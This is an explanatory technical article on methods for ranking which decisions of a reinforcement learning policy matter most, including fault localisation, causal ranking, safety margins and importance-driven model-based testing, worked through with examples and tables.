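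They tested the rankings on good and bad runs collected throughout training. In *LunarLander*, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five runs ranked highest by the unmodified gap had an average reward of 117, and all reached the limit of 1,000 steps. The runs ranked highest by the modified measure had an average reward of 207 and averaged 319 steps. In *Acrobot*, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the improvement was tiny, from 70.0 to 68.8 steps.

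Clifford and colleagues also forced the agent to take a different action at each point of the top-ranked run under each measure, then let it continue with its own policy. Every such change made the result worse in the run chosen by the modified measure, but some changes improved the result in the run chosen by the unmodified gap.

These results show that the modified measure is good at finding successful runs, partly because its second factor rises with the expected return. They don't show that it finds the states most worth testing. Suppose two states both have a gap of 0.4, with V = 0.9 in one and V = 0.4 in the other, and V = 1 at the goal. The modified scores are 0.36 and 0.16, so the state where the agent is already in trouble gets less than half the weight of the other, although a safety tester should give it more.

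### Frequency, danger and other kinds of weight

Importance is easy to confuse with how often the agent visits a state. A standard measure of visit frequency, with earlier visits counting for more, is

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

Even if the robot reaches the bad tile beside the lava in only one run out of 10,000, the gap in safety is still 1/3. Amir and Amir treat how often a state is reached as a separate reason for showing it to people, along with how different it is from the states already chosen.

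Nearness to danger is not the same as importance either. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calls a state "safety-critical" if at least one action could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. This suits the paper's aim of keeping a policy safe on an old task while it learns a new one. But if only the crash itself counts as unsafe, the car's state 50 metres from the wall is not safety-critical, because the car won't hit the wall within the next second even if it coasts. Its state at 10 metres is safety-critical, although the car can no longer avoid the crash. An engineer could also label the positions where a crash is unavoidable as unsafe, but would first have to identify them.

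A state can be unimportant even when failure is likely, as in (0, 0, 0, 0). The state (1, 0, 0, 0) is important by every measure, even though a policy that picks its one good action never fails there. The tester can't know that the policy picks that action without testing it.

Statisticians use the word "importance" differently in *importance sampling*. To study a rare event, they sample it more often than it occurs and give each sample a weight that corrects for this. Suppose the tester starts one run in ten on the bad tile, which the robot would normally reach in one run out of 10,000. Each of these runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, when the tester estimates the overall failure rate. This weight depends only on how much the tester oversampled the tile, not on how much the robot's decision there matters.

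Other researchers rank the parts of a network or its input. Pranger and colleagues mention earlier work that ranks neurons to assess how well a set of tests covers a network. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that most affect the network's decision, such as pixels in an image. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) combines these maps with summaries made up of important states, because the two explain different things. A saliency map might show that the robot's network responds to the lava in the picture, but not whether a different action would have kept the robot safe.

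## How can importance be estimated by running the policy?

A tester who has no model and doesn't trust the action values in the agent's own network can estimate importance by experiment. One way is to change the policy's action in a single state, let the run continue and see whether the outcome changes. Chance also affects the outcome, so each state needs many runs, and there may be thousands of states. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Sun and colleagues instead changed the actions in many states during each run and used statistics to work out which changes mattered.

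### A debugging method applied to policies

The statistics come from software testing. *Spectrum-based fault localisation* searches for a bug by running a program on many tests and recording which lines of code each test executes. A line is suspicious if failing tests execute it more often than passing ones. The tool lists the lines from most to least suspicious, and the developer checks them in that order.

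In the version for policies, states take the place of lines of code. The tester chooses a *default action*, a simple substitute for the policy's action. In their main experiments, Pouget and colleagues used "repeat the previous action", which for a robot driving down a corridor means driving on. The tester also chooses a condition for passing, such as reaching the goal. The procedure then has four steps:

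1. Start a run. When the policy first reaches a state, replace its action there by the default action with a fixed probability, such as 20 per cent. If the run returns to that state, stick to the earlier choice.
2. Mark the finished run as a pass or a fail.
3. After many runs, count four numbers for each state: how many runs replaced the action there and failed, replaced it and passed, kept it and failed, or kept it and passed. Ignore runs that never visited the state.
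4. Turn the four counts into a score and sort the states by it.

Pouget and colleagues adjusted the probability of replacement and the passing condition to get a balance of passes and failures, because almost every run fails if the probability is too high and there are few failures to learn from if it is too low. They used 5,000 runs for each of the simpler environments and either 500 or 1,000 for each Atari game (the paper gives both numbers). The ranking took about half an hour per game on one machine.

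### Working out the scores

Write *r* for runs that replaced the policy's action in a state and *k* for runs that kept it, with a subscript *f* for failing runs and *p* for passing ones. One of the scores that Pouget and colleagues used is the Ochiai formula, which goes back to a 1957 study of where flatfish live around Japan:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{r_f}{\sqrt{(r_f + k_f)(r_f + r_p)}}$$

A state's score is high if most failing runs replaced the action in that state and most runs that replaced it failed. Suppose a tester does ten runs that all pass through states x and y, and five of them fail.

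| State | Replaced, failed | Replaced, passed | Kept, failed | Kept, passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/√(5 × 5) = 0.4 |

State x comes first, as it should, because runs tend to fail without the policy's decision there.

Anyone implementing the method from the paper should be careful with its definition of *e*. In fault localisation, *e* stands for tests that executed a line and *n* for tests that did not. A replaced action corresponds to an executed line, since it is the suspected cause of failure. But the paper defines *e* as the runs that kept the policy's action, and so does the peer-reviewed version by Pouget and colleagues (2021). With those counts, x scores 0.2 and y scores 0.6, which ranks the less important state first. This is probably a slip in the text, because a reversed ranking should have done worse than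 a random one in their experiments, and theirs did much better.

Each run replaces many actions at once, so failing runs often include harmless replacements. With enough runs, the formula can separate these from the harmful ones. Suppose every run passes through the same ten states, each state's action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced, and a run fails exactly when the action in one important state is replaced. In 1,000 runs, about 200 fail, and the important state scores 1. Each of the other nine has its action replaced in about 40 of the failing runs and 160 of the passing ones, so it scores about 0.2.

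The formula is unreliable for states that few runs visit. If only one run visits a state, replaces the action there and then fails for an unrelated reason, the state gets the highest possible score of 1. Another formula, Wong-II, is r_f − r_p, which gives this state a score of only 1, compared with 3 for x. Software testers have found no formula that is best for every program, so Pouget and colleagues used four.

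### How many decisions can a default action replace?

Nobody knows the correct ranking for these environments, so Pouget and colleagues tested theirs indirectly. They built *pruned policies*, which keep the original policy's action in the highest-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, a pruned policy should perform well with only a few of the original decisions. The table gives the 2021 results for reaching 90 per cent of the original reward. For the Atari games, this means 90 per cent of the way from a random policy's score to the original policy's score.

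| Environment | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps using the policy, ranked | Steps using the policy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pruned policy could drop the original decision in more than two thirds of the states. In Riverraid, it had to keep the original decision in nearly all states. In six of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy reached 90 per cent of the reward.

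A policy visits some states far more often than others, so a small share of states can account for most of its decisions. In Demon Attack, the pruned policy kept 20 per cent of states, but these accounted for 98 per cent of its steps, so pruning hardly simplified the agent's behaviour. In nine of the 17 games where the pruned policy recovered, it used the original in more than 90 per cent of steps. In Phoenix, a random order did slightly better by this measure. The method works best in CartPole, Pong and a few other games, where the agent could do without more than half of its decisions.

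These comparisons also favored the ranking in some ways. Pouget and colleagues took the best result from their four formulas at each point but used only one random ranking. They also reported the best performance achieved with a given share of states or less, because restoring more decisions sometimes made a pruned policy worse. For instance, restoring one decision can send the agent into an area where the default action still applies and causes a failure.

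### Treating similar states as one

The counts mean little unless many runs visit the same state. In CartPole, a state consists of four continuous numbers, such as the pole's angle and speed, so two runs almost never visit exactly the same state. Pouget and colleagues therefore used an *abstraction*, a rule that groups similar states and gives them one score. They rounded the four numbers and ignored their signs, so a pole leaning left counts the same as one leaning right.

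Ignoring the sign is justified only because the default action, "repeat the previous action", works the same way on both sides. If the default were "push right", it would straighten a pole leaning right but knock over one leaning left, and a shared score would not show this difference.

For Atari games, Pouget and colleagues shrank the screen to 18 × 14 pixels with nine levels of grey. This was still too detailed for Boxing, where about 75 per cent of the states the pruned policy visited had not appeared in any of the runs used for the ranking. Pruned policies take the default action in unranked states, so even the one that kept every ranked decision recovered only about 30 per cent of the original performance.

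An abstraction designed for a particular game can work better. For Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, Pouget and colleagues tried an abstraction that recorded only the positions of the ball and paddle. The pruned policy then followed the original in only 41 per cent of steps, down from 54 per cent with the general abstraction, but it had to keep a larger share of the states.

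A coarse abstraction makes safety testing less reliable. If it groups the tile beside the lava with a tile further away, both get the same score, which understates the danger of the tile beside the lava. Querying the policy on the safer tile also doesn't show what it does on the more dangerous one.

### Why pruning is only indirect evidence

Good performance after pruning shows that the default action is good enough in the low-ranked states taken together, but not that the states are in the right order. Any order that puts the same states in the top 31 per cent gives the same pruned policy at that cutoff.

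Average reward also barely depends on rare states. Suppose the robot reaches the bad tile beside the lava in only one run out of 10,000. Pouget and colleagues measured each pruned policy over 50 or 100 runs, and the robot would almost certainly not reach that tile in so few. A ranking that put the tile last would then score just as well as one that put it first, though a safety tester would much prefer the second.

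A simple alternative is to rank states by how often the agent visits them. In CartPole, restoring the original policy in a small share of states, the most visited ones, recovers most of the reward, but the agent then follows the original policy on nearly every step. Frequency also seems to differ from importance, since the pole is usually near the centre but Pouget and colleagues' scores are highest when it is close to falling.

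### Better or worse than the default

The ranking measures how much the policy's action improves on the default action, not the gap between the best and worst actions. In a MiniGrid maze, the highest scores are mostly at the points where the agent has to turn, and the straight stretches score low. If the default action were "turn left", the straight stretches would score much higher.

Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiments with "take a random action" as the default. They found that most games changed little and concluded that the choice of default did not affect their findings, but some individual games changed a lot. The share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 42 to 96 per cent in Pong and fell from 97 to 71 per cent in Phoenix. Three games in which pruning had worked, including Riverraid, no longer reached 90 per cent of the reward.

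A bigger difficulty for a tester looking for mistakes is that the policy's worst decision can end up far down the list. Suppose the policy drives the robot forward beside the lava and the default action would have turned it away. Runs that replace the policy's action are then *more* likely to pass, so the state gets a low score. If the default action is also "forward", replacing the policy's action changes nothing, and the state looks routine. The tester could look for harmful decisions by reading the list from the bottom, but this would not help when the policy and the default make the same mistake.

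A small experiment in CartPole also suggests that testing only the top-ranked states may miss many of a policy's mistakes. Pouget and colleagues compared a good policy, with an average reward of 200, to a poor one, with 97, whose training they had stopped early. In the top 10 per cent of states, as ranked for the good policy, the two chose the same action 80 per cent of the time. Over all states, they agreed only about 64 per cent of the time, not much more than the 50 per cent expected of two unrelated policies choosing between two actions. Pouget and colleagues think that training gets the most important decisions right first, which would leave many of a half-trained policy's mistakes further down the ranking.

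### Changing one decision at a time

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the fault-localisation score with a direct estimate of cause and effect. They asked how much return the agent would lose, on average, if it took a random action in place of the policy's action a in state s:

$$C(s,a) = V_a - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{random}}\big[V_{a'}\big]$$

Here V_a is the expected return of a run in which the agent takes action a in state s, and V_{a′} is the expected return if it takes a random action a′ there instead. The agent follows its own policy at every other step. The score is easy to interpret because it is in units of reward, and it doesn't require labeling runs as passes or fails.

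McNamee and Chockler compared the two scores in 20 MiniGrid environments with lava, again by pruning. Overall, the causal score performed about as well as fault localisation. They call the results preliminary and argue for their method mainly because it is more direct and easier to interpret.

Changing one decision at a time can miss decisions that matter only jointly. For example, suppose a drone passes two charging stations on its way home and needs to stop at only one, but its policy stops at both. If the tester replaces just one stop, the drone still gets home, so both decisions have a causal score of 0, even though replacing both would make the drone crash.

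Fault localisation can detect this pair because it replaces several actions in the same run. With a replacement probability of 20 per cent, it removes both stops in about 40 of 1,000 runs. Each stop scores 40/√(40 × 200), or about 0.45, compared with 0.09 for an irrelevant state. With five stations, it removes all five stops in only one run in 3,125, so the tester may never see a crash.

### Ranking groups of states

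Levin and Chockler (2024) doubt that any single state matters much in more complex environments, so *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* finds and ranks groups of states. The method starts with two sets of runs. In one set, the agent takes the default action in most states, and when a run succeeds, they record the few states where it followed the policy. In the other set, the agent takes the default action in only a few states, and when a run fails, they record the states where it took the default action.

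Each record is a list of states, much as a document is a list of words, so Levin and Chockler adapted a method for finding the characteristic words of a document. A state gets a large positive weight if it belongs to a small group that was enough for a high reward, and a large negative weight if it belongs to a small group whose replacement made the run fail. States that appear in many lists count for somewhat less. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding quantities that vary together, then groups states that tend to have large weights in the same lists into clusters. For each cluster, they run the policy with the default action everywhere outside it, then rank the clusters by the reward achieved.

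Levin and Chockler highlight two Atari games that suited the method. In Bowling, clusters recovered most of the reward with far fewer states than fault localisation, but ranking states by frequency needed fewer still. Measured by steps, one version of clustering reached 80 per cent of the reward before the frequency ranking, which reached 95 per cent first. In Krull, one version of clustering beat all the other rankings when measured by share of steps. They infer that some states in Krull are neither especially common nor important on their own, but matter a lot together.

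In many other games, clustering beat either fault localisation or the frequency ranking, but not both. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods, so their results are stronger evidence that joint effects exist than that clustering is a general replacement. Clusters are also less precise for testing, because a poor result for a cluster doesn't show which of its decisions caused it.

### How much damage do random actions do?

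Testers have no reliable standard for checking the rankings described so far. Earlier researchers often checked a ranking by disturbing the agent in the highest-ranked states. This can expose routine states that rank too high, but it misses critical states that rank too low because nobody disturbs the agent there.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, defined a standard that applies to every moment of a run. They call it *true criticality*, the expected loss of return if the agent takes n random actions in a row, starting at time t, and then goes back to its policy π:

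$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{return}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi \text{ with } n \text{ random actions from } t}[\text{return}]$$

The same formula works for the probability of staying safe. If the robot's policy turns it away from the lava, the true criticality for n = 1 is 1/21, which equals the gap between the best and average actions there. With larger n, the measure also covers combinations of mistakes that happen close together, but it would miss the drone's two charging stops if they were an hour apart.

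To estimate true criticality, Grushin and colleagues run the simulator up to time t and save its state. They record the return when the agent carries on normally. Then they reload the saved state many times, with different random actions each time, and average the difference between the normal return and the return with random actions. They stop when a 95 per cent confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 either side of the average, which takes about 96 trials if the difference has a standard deviation of 1.

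They also cut each trial off after h steps. If rewards behave similarly throughout the run, the cutoff misses a share γ^h of the effect. With the robot's discount factor of 0.95, that share falls below 1 per cent at 90 steps. But a 90-step trial would miss a crash that reliably happens 200 steps after the mistake. The tester also needs a simulator that can save and reload its state, or at least replay a run exactly.

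True criticality is a reliable measure of importance only if the policy is good. If the policy drives the robot towards the lava, random actions may well save it, and the measure becomes negative just when the robot most needs help. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a better definition.

### From cheap estimates to safety margins

Running dozens of simulations at every step is too slow for monitoring an agent in use, so Grushin and colleagues combined true criticality with a *proxy*, a rough measure of importance that a computer can calculate immediately. Their proxy was the gap between the best and worst actions according to the agent's own network, measured in action values for one type of agent and log probabilities for the other.

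They let the agent play 1,000 games and picked one moment in each. In half the games, they chose the moment at random. In the other half, they spread the choices over low and high proxy values, because high values are rare. At each moment, they recorded the proxy and the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

In *Beamrider*, one random action rarely did much harm unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 random actions usually did noticeable harm even when the proxy was around 1. Because losses varied widely at similar proxy values, Grushin and colleagues used the proxy to find a limit that the loss exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, rather than to predict the loss itself.

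From these limits they calculated the *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss may exceed a tolerance set by the user. Suppose that at moments with a certain proxy value, the limit is 0.3 after one random action, 0.8 after two and 1.4 after four. With a tolerance of 1, the safety margin is two actions. Three might also stay within the tolerance, but the limit for three wasn't measured. The results form a table, so a monitoring program only has to calculate the proxy and look up the margin.

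Grushin and colleagues calculated the limits from 800 of the games played and checked them against the other 200. Across two games, two types of agent and all six numbers of random actions, the loss stayed within the limit 93 to 100 per cent of the time.

### Do low margins predict losses?

The 2023 and 2024 papers report the same test of whether the margins signal danger. Grushin and colleagues took two agents, one trained with the APE-X method and the other with A3C, and calculated the margins shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed in each of 100 games of *Beamrider*.

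| Agent and tolerance | Average margin over the game | 4 steps before the loss | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |

The margins were clearly lower just before a loss. The A3C agent's margins were already well below average four steps earlier, but the APE-X agent's were about the same as usual at that point, so a supervisor would have had little warning. A margin of zero is also a weak warning sign for the APE-X agent, because its average margin at a tolerance of 0.5 was below one throughout the game.

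In their 2024 paper, Grushin and colleagues mainly claim that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent roughly half of the A3C agent's losses. They base this on the finding, described earlier, that the proxy was in its top 5 per cent just before 47 per cent of these losses, compared with 22 per cent of the APE-X agent's losses. They did not test whether a supervisor could still have saved the ship at those moments. A correct warning one step before destruction may come too late to prevent it.

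### Unvisited states and rare failures

All of these methods learn only from states that the agent reaches in the runs. Pouget and colleagues give every unvisited state the lowest possible score, so their ranking doesn't distinguish unvisited states from unimportant ones. Replacing actions helps a little, since it pushes the agent into states that its own policy usually avoids.

Rare states are hard to rank even if a run reaches them. A ranking based on 5,000 runs has about a 61 per cent chance of missing the tile that the robot visits in one run out of 10,000, assuming that replacing actions elsewhere doesn't change this rate. If just one run visits the tile, the tile's Ochiai score depends almost entirely on luck. The score is 1 if that run happened to replace the action and fail, and otherwise the tile ranks at the bottom.

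Safety margins can also miss rare failures because they limit the expected loss. If a random action has a 1 per cent chance of losing the agent 20 points and otherwise has no effect, the expected loss is 0.2, so the action appears acceptable under a tolerance of 0.5. The 95 per cent limit also allows larger expected losses at one moment in 20, and those moments could include a dangerous state. Grushin and colleagues have yet to study stricter limits in detail.

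More runs make the estimates more precise, but they cannot prove that a state is harmless, just as test runs without failures cannot prove that a policy is safe. The tester needs the transition probabilities for a proof.

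## How can importance be computed from a model and used to choose tests?

A tester who knows the transition probabilities can calculate how much a decision matters instead of estimating it from runs. Pranger and colleagues call their method for this *importance-driven model-based testing* (IMT). The algorithm computes the best and worst outcomes still possible from every state, queries the policy in the states where its choice matters most, and repeats the calculation with those choices fixed.

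### The best and worst possible policies

IMT relies on *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to satisfy a precisely stated property. For a known policy, the formula in the first section gives this probability. Before making any queries, the tester doesn't know what the policy does, but a model checker can still find the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe across all possible policies.

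*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a children's board game called Orchard. Players roll a die to pick fruit from four trees and must finish before a raven arrives. One side of the die lets them choose which fruit to pick. The model checker Storm calculates that players who always choose well win with probability 0.63.

Trying every policy is rarely possible. The robot on the slippery floor has seven actions in each of 196 states, which makes 7¹⁹⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁶⁵, deterministic policies. *Value iteration* avoids this by working backwards from the end of a run. With no steps left, every state that isn't already unsafe counts as safe. With one step left, the probability of staying safe after an action is the average of the safety values of the states it might lead to, weighted by the transition probabilities. The best policy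 takes the action with the highest average, and the worst policy takes the one with the lowest. The results for one step are then used to calculate those for two steps, and so on.

Pranger and colleagues call the two results the *optimistic estimate* and the *pessimistic estimate*. In symbols, with n steps left,

$$e_{opt}(s,a,n) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; e_{opt}(s',n-1)$$

$$e_{opt}(s,n) = \max_a e_{opt}(s,a,n)$$

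$$e_{pes}(s,n) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; e_{pes}(s',n-1)$$

Both estimates are 0 in unsafe states. In all other states they are 1 when n = 0.

For example, suppose a drone in a gusty spot can either leave, which is completely safe, or hover, which makes it crash with probability 0.01 per step. The optimistic estimate is 1 for any number of steps. The pessimistic estimate is 0.99 for one step, 0.98 for two and 0.37 for 100, because the worst policy keeps hovering.

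### When to stop calculating

Each pass over the states extends the calculation by one step. If the safety property covers a fixed number of steps, that many passes give the answer, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*. Pranger and colleagues used a limit of 200 steps for *Skiing*, but none for the robot or the drone. Without a limit, the values only get closer to the right answer, so the software has to stop at some point.

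Stopping when another pass barely changes the values can give a badly wrong result. Suppose hovering carried a crash risk of one in ten million per step. The first pass would lower the pessimistic estimate from 1 to 0.9999999. If the software stopped at changes below one in a million, it would report that the drone is almost certainly safe, although a drone that hovers forever is certain to crash.

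*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that popular model checkers had no reliable stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade earlier. Newer methods calculate an upper and a lower bound for each value and stop when the two are close enough. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents a variant with such guarantees that also works for expected rewards. A tester who wants to prove safety should use one of these methods, since a pessimistic estimate that is too high could lead them to pass an unsafe policy.

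The computed probabilities also depend on the required precision. Storm's error tolerance is normally 0.000001. When Volk and colleagues raised it to 0.1, the reported chance of winning Orchard fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

### Ranking the states

IMT ranks a state by the largest difference that the choice of action makes to the optimistic estimate:

$$\text{rank}(s,n) = \max_{a,a'} \big(e_{opt}(s,a,n) - e_{opt}(s,a',n)\big)$$

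A state's rank is the difference in the probability of staying safe between its best and worst actions, when each is followed by the best continuation. Value iteration already calculates e_opt for every action to find the best one, so computing the rank takes only one more subtraction per state.

The same formula works for the probability of winning a game. Volk and colleagues show a state in a small version of Orchard, with two kinds of fruit, where the players can choose either kind. One choice gives them a 19/24 probability of winning and the other 20/27, so the state's rank is about 0.05. Most states of the game allow only one action, so their rank is 0.

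*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to sort states into categories. Pranger and Könighofer worked on both this paper and IMT. An action's risk is the probability of a safety violation if the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards, which is 1 minus the optimistic estimate. A state is *safe* if every action has an acceptable risk, *critical* if only some do, and *dangerous* if none does. If the agent has already violated the property, the state is *unsafe*.

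Unlike the rank, these categories depend on a threshold. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 0.1. A state whose two actions have risks of 0.08 and 0.12 is critical, although its rank is only 0.04. A state with risks of 0.2 and 0.9 is dangerous and has a rank of 0.7, although no choice there can make the policy pass.

Rieder and colleagues developed the categories to explain a *shield*, a program that blocks risky actions while the agent runs. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, had already used model checking to calculate the risk of each action for a shield. Their shield could, for example, block every action that is more than twice as risky as the safest one available. The risk calculation for a shield can assume that the agent will avoid high risks later, because the shield will block them. IMT also needs the pessimistic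 estimate because a tester can't assume that the agent will avoid those risks.

### The testing loop

IMT starts with a model, a deterministic policy, a safety property and a safety threshold δ. The tester also chooses how many queries to make per round, m, and how large a difference between the two estimates is acceptable, ε. Each round has five steps:

1. Calculate the optimistic and pessimistic estimates for every state.
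2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate is at least δ, and as failing if its optimistic estimate is below δ. All other states remain undecided.
3. Stop if the two estimates differ by less than ε in every state, or if the testing budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, rank the states and query the policy in the m highest-ranked ones.
5. In each of those states, delete every action from the model except the one the policy chose. Then return to step 1.

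The verdicts in step 2 follow because the tested policy is one of the policies that agree with the queries so far, so its probability of staying safe lies between the pessimistic and optimistic estimates. As the tester deletes actions, fewer policies remain possible, so the optimistic estimate cannot rise and the pessimistic one cannot fall.

Some states fail in the first round, before the tester makes any queries, because no policy could meet the threshold from them. The car 30 metres from the wall is an example. The tester should list these states separately, as Pranger and colleagues do in their drone results.

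The IMT paper's text at one point defines a state as unsafe if its optimistic estimate is *at most* δ, while the pseudocode correctly requires the estimate to be *below* δ. For the robot, δ is 1, and no probability exceeds 1, so the "at most" version would mark every state as unsafe.

The second detail is that the implementation has to leave out deleted actions when it computes the rank. The paper's formula includes all actions, although the text implies this restriction by referring to "available actions". A deleted action has a calculated value of 0. If it were included and the policy's action in a state were safe with probability 0.95, that state would get a rank of 0.95 − 0 after the query and could stay at the top of the list forever. With deleted actions left out, a state that the tester has already queried has a rank of 0.

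### An example with three states

Suppose an agent starts in state s1, where "near" leads to s2 and "far" leads to s3. In s2, "turn" is safe with probability 0.95 and "forward" with probability 0.2. In s3, the two actions are safe with probabilities 1 and 0.98. The tester sets δ to 0.9 and ε to 0.1 and makes one query per round. The first round gives these results:

| State | Optimistic estimate | Pessimistic estimate | Rank | Verdict |
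|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | undecided |
| s2 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.75 | undecided |
| s3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | safe |

State s3 passes without a query because both actions there are safe enough. From s1, the best policy chooses "far" and stays safe with probability 1, while the worst policy chooses "near" and then "forward" and stays safe with probability 0.2. If the agent acts optimally after its choice in s1, "far" is safe with probability 1 and "near" with probability 0.95, so the rank of s1 is only 0.05.

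The tester therefore queries the policy in s2. If the policy turns, both estimates for s2 become 0.95, and s2 passes. State s1 passes too, because even the worst choice there now leads to a state that is safe with probability 0.95. The largest remaining difference between the estimates is 0.05, in s1. This is below ε, so IMT stops after one query with a verdict for all three states.

If the policy goes forward in s2, both estimates for s2 become 0.2, and s2 fails. Going near from s1 is then safe with probability 0.2, while going far is still safe with probability 1, so the rank of s1 rises from 0.05 to 0.8. The tester queries s1 next and needs no further queries after that. If the policy goes near, s1 fails, and if it goes far, s1 passes with a pessimistic estimate of 0.98.

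The estimates differ the most in s1, by 0.8, but most of this difference comes from what might happen later in s2. If the tester queried s1 first and the policy went near, both s1 and s2 would remain undecided. If it went far, s1 would pass, but the tester would still have to query s2. Ranking by differences in the optimistic estimate separates the effect of a decision from the effects of possible later mistakes.

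If the policy turns in s2, a tester who queried the three states in random order would need two queries on average, compared with one for IMT. If the policy goes forward instead, the tester would need about 2.7 on average, compared with two for IMT.

More queries per round mean fewer recalculations, but the tester chooses some states from an outdated ranking. With two queries per round, for example, the tester would query s2 and s1 together at the start, and querying s1 would be unnecessary if the policy turns in s2. Pranger and colleagues used 10 queries per round for the robot and 500 for the drone.

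### How an unsafe region grows backwards

In the example, one bad decision made an earlier decision important. In longer runs, this can repeat, with each bad decision making an earlier one important. The table shows this for the car driving towards a wall, with a policy that never brakes. The ranks change as the tester queries the policy at one distance after another.

| Distance to the wall | Before any query | After querying 50 m | After querying 70 m | After querying 90 m |
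|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 70 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, only the decision at 50 metres matters, because the optimistic estimate assumes that the car will brake there if it hasn't already. When the query shows that it won't, coasting at 70 metres makes a crash certain, so the decision at 70 metres becomes critical. IMT's first ranking doesn't depend on the policy, but later rankings increasingly do, because each query replaces an assumption about the best continuation with what the policy does.

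The region stops growing when the policy makes a good decision. If the car coasts at 50 metres but brakes at 70, it is safe from 70 metres, and also from 90 and 110, since either action there leads to safety. Two queries are then enough to classify every state in the table. The developer also learns where the mistake is, and that it affects the car only if the car starts closer to the wall or gets there some other way.

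The region can also stop growing when actions lead to failing states only with low probability. If an action leads to the failing state s2 with probability 0.1 and to complete safety otherwise, it is safe with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, which is still above the threshold of 0.9.

Pranger and colleagues suggest this process for debugging, since the tester can follow the edge of the unsafe region outwards from the hazard until the region contains every state from which the policy is unsafe. But the process can take many rounds. If the car makes 100 decisions per second, a policy that never brakes would have about 350 bad decisions between 110 and 40 metres, and only one of them would have a rank above 0 at any time. Testing more states per round would not help, because the tester can't tell which state comes next until the computer has recalculated the estimates.

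### Decisions that the rank underestimates

The rank is calculated as if the agent will make the best choices after the current action, even if it returns immediately to the same state, where a deterministic policy would repeat its decision. For example, if the drone that can leave a gusty spot or hover there hovers for one step and then leaves, it is safe with probability 0.99, so the rank is only 0.01. But a deterministic policy that hovers once will hover every time, so without a step limit the drone is certain to crash.

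IMT can still find this mistake, because the two estimates for the state are 1 and 0, so the loop continues until the tester queries it or runs out of budget. A query would show that the policy hovers and lower the optimistic estimate to 0. But the tester may query many higher-ranked states first. In their robot experiment, Pranger and colleagues never queried states with ranks close to 0, which saves queries but could leave a state like this undecided.

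"Importance-Driven Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies" also describes its choice of tests as optimal, meaning that IMT always queries the states currently most critical for safety. This is true if rank measures how critical a state is, but it doesn't guarantee the most verdicts for a given number of queries. Suppose one state has a rank of 0.75 and no other state leads to it, while another has a rank of 0.70 and lies on the only path from 100 other states. IMT queries the state ranked 0.75 first, although a query in the other could settle 101 states.

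The published algorithm also ranks states that already have a verdict. For example, a state with two actions, safe with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, fails at δ = 0.9 whichever action the policy chooses, but the algorithm may still query the policy there because the state's rank is 0.6. The policy's answer can make the estimates for other states more precise if they sometimes lead to this one. If the tester only wants verdicts and has few queries left, undecided states are usually a better choice.

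### What each round costs

Computing the estimates takes most of a model checker's time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, one pass of value iteration takes up to |A||S|² steps, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, but fewer if each action leads to only a few states. For the robot, the upper limit is 7 × 196², or about 270,000 steps. But six of its actions have one possible outcome each and moving forward has at most five, so a pass covers at most 196 × (6 + 5) = 2,156 transitions.

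| Step | Cost per round |
|---|---|
| Calculate the estimates | n passes over all transitions, for each estimate |
| Rank the states | proportional to \|S\| log \|S\|, for sorting |
| Query the policy | m evaluations of the network |
| Delete actions | at most proportional to \|S\| × \|A\| |

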